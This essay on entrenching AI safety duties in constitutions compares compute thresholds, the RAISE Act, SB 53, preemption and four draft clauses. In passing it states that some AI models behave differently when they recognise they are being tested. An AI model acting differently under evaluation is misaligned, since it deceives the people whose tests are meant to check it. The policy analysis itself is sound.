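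| Theft of a model | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

A few changes made the law stricter. It now addresses harms involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100, and a new state office can add reporting requirements without new legislation. That office opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act a week later. Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this kind, according to AEI's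 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The White House then sought to act without Congress through Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws by implication. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC objected to each step on the ground that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws.

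These efforts may still have had an effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

Congress can override state law, and its members have drafted two bills that would do so. The broader one is the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced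 AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The November elections changed the outlook by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democratic sponsor, now wants the Act to set a minimum that states may exceed.

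### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a constitution fixed the threshold at 10^26 operations. The number would stay the same while developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. If training efficiency tripled every year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A model that once took 10^26 operations would then take about 4 × 10^23.

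Tripling is close to a widely used estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, found in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is *h* months, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months.

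| Halving time | Operations needed after two years | Operations needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 |

Campaigners in Ohio propose a limit of 25 megawatts for data centres. At the middle rate, a data centre just under that limit could do in 22 hours what now takes more than five months, even with the same chips. Epoch's figures cover models up to 2023 and measure only how well those models predict text. A later Epoch estimate, based on many tests of ability, was higher, so progress may be faster than the middle rate. But these are averages, and some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

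The threshold is even less reliable because SB 53 and the RAISE Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model that works longer on each problem, or tries many solutions and keeps the best, can match one that took far more computation to train. If this extra work made up for a tenfold reduction in training computation, the training requirement after five years at the middle rate would be about 5 × 10^22 operations, or one two-thousandth of the threshold.

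A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The original RAISE Act covered such models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the final version does not mention them.

The threshold also becomes too low to single out frontier models as training runs grow. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the definition covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Computation in the largest training runs has been growing at least fourfold a year. If that continues for five years, a threshold meant to cover only the frontier would have to rise a thousandfold, to about 10^29 operations. A threshold meant to cover everything as capable as today's largest models would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23. Legislators can leave this conflict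 unresolved in a statute for a year or two, but anyone who writes a permanent number has to decide which purpose it serves.

Training computation may not remain the best thing to measure. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would require developers to report each month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the state could cap the share for frontier research and set a minimum for reducing risks. Someone drafting a constitution around training runs in 2023 would not have anticipated this approach.

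### A clause with a fixed number

The simplest clause would copy the existing threshold:

> Nobody may release an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations before testing it for capabilities that could cause mass harm and reporting the results to a public authority.

The wording binds developers directly but leaves open who could sue them. Chile lets people bring constitutional complaints against companies, but the New York residents beside the High Acres landfill could not enforce their environmental right against its operator. The drafters would have to give residents an express right to enforce the clause, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave enforcement to the Attorney General.

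A court could compare the number of operations used in training with the limit, but only the developer has the records needed to count them. SB 53 tells officials to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Volunteers were able to photograph the tree stumps in the Adirondacks, but people who suspected an illegal training run would have nothing similar to photograph.

A hostile legislature could keep the compute threshold but pass a law changing how compute is counted. It might exclude reinforcement learning, treat each stage of training as a separate model, or ignore the compute used to train the large model behind a distilled one. Even more simply, it could weaken the rules that apply above the threshold. Both versions of New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations, so a clause that fixed this number would not have preserved the first version's ban on dangerous releases or its larger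 penalties.

The clause would also be hard to correct. If 10^26 turned out to be too high, dangerous models below it would be exempt from the clause's duty to test until an amendment passed, although the legislature could regulate them by statute in the meantime. If it turned out to be too low, even a large majority of legislators could not exempt a harmless weather model by statute. The German court made the same argument against rigid technical rules in *Kalkar*, but correcting a constitutional clause would take longer.

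A relative measure, such as the ten models trained with the most computation each year, would keep up with the frontier. But developers could not tell before training whether the clause applied to them, and the clause would not cover a dangerous model that ranked eleventh.

### A duty to legislate for evaluation

Drafters could instead entrench the duty to evaluate and leave the threshold to ordinary law:

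> The legislature shall by law require developers to evaluate AI models that could cause severe harm before using or releasing them, by methods that reflect current scientific knowledge. It shall review that law every two years.

This is a state-duty clause with a deadline, and courts have been willing to enforce such duties. The German and South Korean courts both told parliament to fill a gap in its climate targets, but left the figures to parliament. A court could easily see that the legislature had passed no evaluation law or had missed a review date.

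Standing would be harder to establish, at least in Germany. The climate complainants could sue because current emissions threatened their own future freedom, and AI risk has no obvious equivalent. A quarter of the Bundestag's members could refer a weak evaluation law to the court, but that procedure reviews existing laws, so it would be of little use if parliament had passed none. The clause would therefore need to specify who may sue over a missing law.

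A majority that disliked regulation would probably pass a weak evaluation law instead of refusing to pass one. It could let each company pick its own tests, as SB 53 largely does. The phrase "current scientific knowledge" gives a court a basis for reviewing such a law, because experts could testify that a questionnaire is not an evaluation. Experts would agree much less on which of several serious tests is enough, and judges in the climate cases avoided that kind of question. Both versions of the RAISE Act would probably satisfy the clause, so it would not have prevented New York's retreat.

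The clause does little harm if its drafters were mistaken. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test, and researchers might conclude that evaluations before release reveal too little. The legislature could then change the methods, or add liability and security rules, without amending the constitution. At worst, the law would require tests that no longer reveal much.

### Published reasons for weaker rules

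A third approach accepts that legislatures will sometimes loosen the rules and makes them explain why:

> A law or order that reduces protection against severe risks from AI shall take effect only ninety days after the publication of the reasons and evidence for it.

SB 53 already applies the same approach to companies when they rewrite their safety frameworks. The delay also answers Waldron's objection to entrenchment, because the majority still makes the final decision and opponents get time to organise.

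Where residents can challenge unlawful statutes, a court could check whether the government had published reasons and waited, but it would have more trouble deciding whether protection had fallen. New York's 2026 amendment cut penalties by 90 per cent, but it also lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and gave a new office the power to make rules. Judges would have to either weigh these changes against each other or require reasons for every reduction, however small. The second option is more practical because they would not have to judge the law as a whole.

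Hochul published a reason for the amendment, so she would have met a requirement only to state one. A requirement to provide evidence would have been harder to meet. A lack of "adequate specificity" may be a good reason to rewrite a vague duty, but it does not explain why a company that breaks a clear one should pay a tenth of the original penalty. If the US Constitution had contained the clause, it would have mattered most for Biden's Order 14110, because President Trump's stated reasons for revoking that order had nothing to do with AI.

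A legislature could most easily evade the clause by doing nothing. If it leaves a threshold at 10^26 operations while training becomes more efficient, protection declines every month without a new law. It can also leave the responsible agency understaffed, the problem Ziaja found among environmental managers in Montana and Hawaii. The drafters could reduce this risk by requiring a published explanation whenever the legislature rejects or ignores an official recommendation to update the threshold.

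If the protected rule is bad, the clause leaves the public under it for about three more months. Less visibly, the clause may make legislators hesitate to try a strict rule if they know they will have to defend its removal in court.

### An evaluator that can go to court

The last draft creates an institution:

> An independent office shall have access to AI models that could cause severe harm, publish its findings and recommend thresholds each year. It may ask the courts to review any law, decision or failure to act that prevents this work. Parliament may reduce the office's budget only by a two-thirds vote.

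This clause resolves the question of standing by letting the office itself sue. It also gives someone outside the companies access to the facts. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a campaign group like those that bring environmental cases would usually lack the evidence to sue. An office whose existence depends on the clause would have strong reasons to defend it. Chilton and Versteeg explain the strength of union and party rights in the same way.

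A court could manage this task without deciding how dangerous a model is. It could establish whether a developer had refused access, whether parliament had cut the budget and whether ministers had suppressed a report.

California's AB 1, another bill introduced in December 2026, would create some of this by statute. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the state's emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Constitutional drafters might do better to leave such powers to statute, since an entrenched office that could stop a whole industry would be hard to correct if its staff were wrong.

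Politicians can weaken an independent body by appointing loyalists, leaving posts vacant, classifying its findings or keeping salaries too low to hire people who understand the models. Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007. After a new majority replaced the constitution, the office became part of the general ombudsman's office from 2012, with fewer powers of its own. Better drafting could prevent some of this interference, for example by letting courts or universities nominate the members. It could not have prevented the Hungarian change, because the majority was large enough to write a new constitution.

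The office could also fail without any hostile act. Its evaluators might come from the companies they test and expect to return to them. If the office wrongly declared a model safe, the developer could use that finding in its defence. Publishing the evaluations would help because outside researchers could examine the methods, although some results on weapons would have to remain secret.

A drafter could combine this clause with the duty to legislate, so that the office could enforce that duty. But this would protect the existence of an evaluation system better than its strictness. For instance, the office could not have challenged New York's lower penalties unless they prevented its work.

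### When federal or EU law prevails

All four clauses would be weaker in an American state constitution than in a national one, because federal law can preempt state constitutions. A rule in California's constitution would be safe from repeal by the state legislature, but Congress could still preempt it. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Much would depend on Congress's wording. As Broadband Breakfast explains, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A state clause with a fixed number would probably fail, since it makes developers report their tests. The independent office would lose much of its access to models if courts treated its work as auditing. A duty to legislate might remain in the state constitution, because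 the Supreme Court does not let Congress give orders to state legislatures. Federal law would still override the statute that the clause required. The rule on published reasons would survive most easily because it governs the state's own procedure, though it would have fewer state rules to protect.

Under Trahan's plan for a federal minimum, by contrast, stricter state rules would stand, but courts or an agency would have to decide which rules are stricter. That could be awkward when each set of rules is stricter in some respects, as with the two versions of the RAISE Act.

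The Court of Justice held in 1970 that even a national constitution cannot prevent EU law from applying. The AI Act is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on developing and selling AI unless it expressly allows them, and it gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A Greek or German clause with a lower compute threshold would therefore have little effect on models sold in the EU. National courts sometimes resist the primacy of EU law. Germany's Constitutional Court reserves the right to protect the core principles of Article 79(3), such as human dignity, but a compute threshold would hardly qualify as one. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a national clause could regulate those more freely.

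A national parliament also cannot repeal the AI Act. Changing it requires a Commission proposal, a majority in the European Parliament and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. These requirements already give the EU's rules a kind of functional entrenchment, although the same institutions can amend them without changing any constitution.

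Neither level of government can fully control developers abroad. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", and the EU requires foreign companies to comply if they put a model on its market. Companies have good reason to comply when the market is large, but a small country has less leverage because a developer could withdraw its product. Market rules also give a government no control over a model that a foreign company uses only internally, and very little over one whose weights anyone can download. A clause could oblige the state to restrict the use of such a model, but could not ensure that it was tested during development.

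### The case for statutes, agencies and treaties

Legislators can improve ordinary legislation quickly, which gives it a large advantage over all four clauses. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required third-party audits, a requirement that a committee of the California State Assembly had proposed adding. Two years later, he was reviving parts of the bill after a series of accidents that few people had predicted in detail. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. On this view, disclosure gives legislators the information they need to write better rules later, and entrenching the present ones would be premature.

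The argument is persuasive for thresholds and testing methods but less so for the basic duty to evaluate. New York's legislature weakened its law as quickly as California's legislature proposed to strengthen its own. A constitutional minimum would also leave legislators free to go further, unless the same constitution contained a right to compute. The better objection to entrenching the duty now is that nobody yet knows which kind of evaluation works, so a clause general enough to avoid prescribing the wrong kind may require very little.

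Agencies can change a compute threshold even faster. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would have had an agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the summary on LegiPlex. SB 53 lets the Department of Technology only advise, so the threshold of 10^26 operations stays until the legislature changes it. The EU's delegated acts are closer to the vetoed bill. An agency's speed is useful only if its leaders want to keep the rule effective, since they could raise the threshold until it covered nobody. A statute can limit this risk by stating the threshold's purpose and requiring the agency to publish its reasons for any change.

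Of these instruments, only treaties can place duties on several governments at once. One legislature can't easily rewrite a treaty because the other parties have to agree, although a government can often withdraw. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits then bind all parties without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could similarly entrench the duty to evaluate and let the parties adjust the compute threshold. It would need to include the United States and China, where most of the largest developers are, and give each some way to verify the other's training runs.
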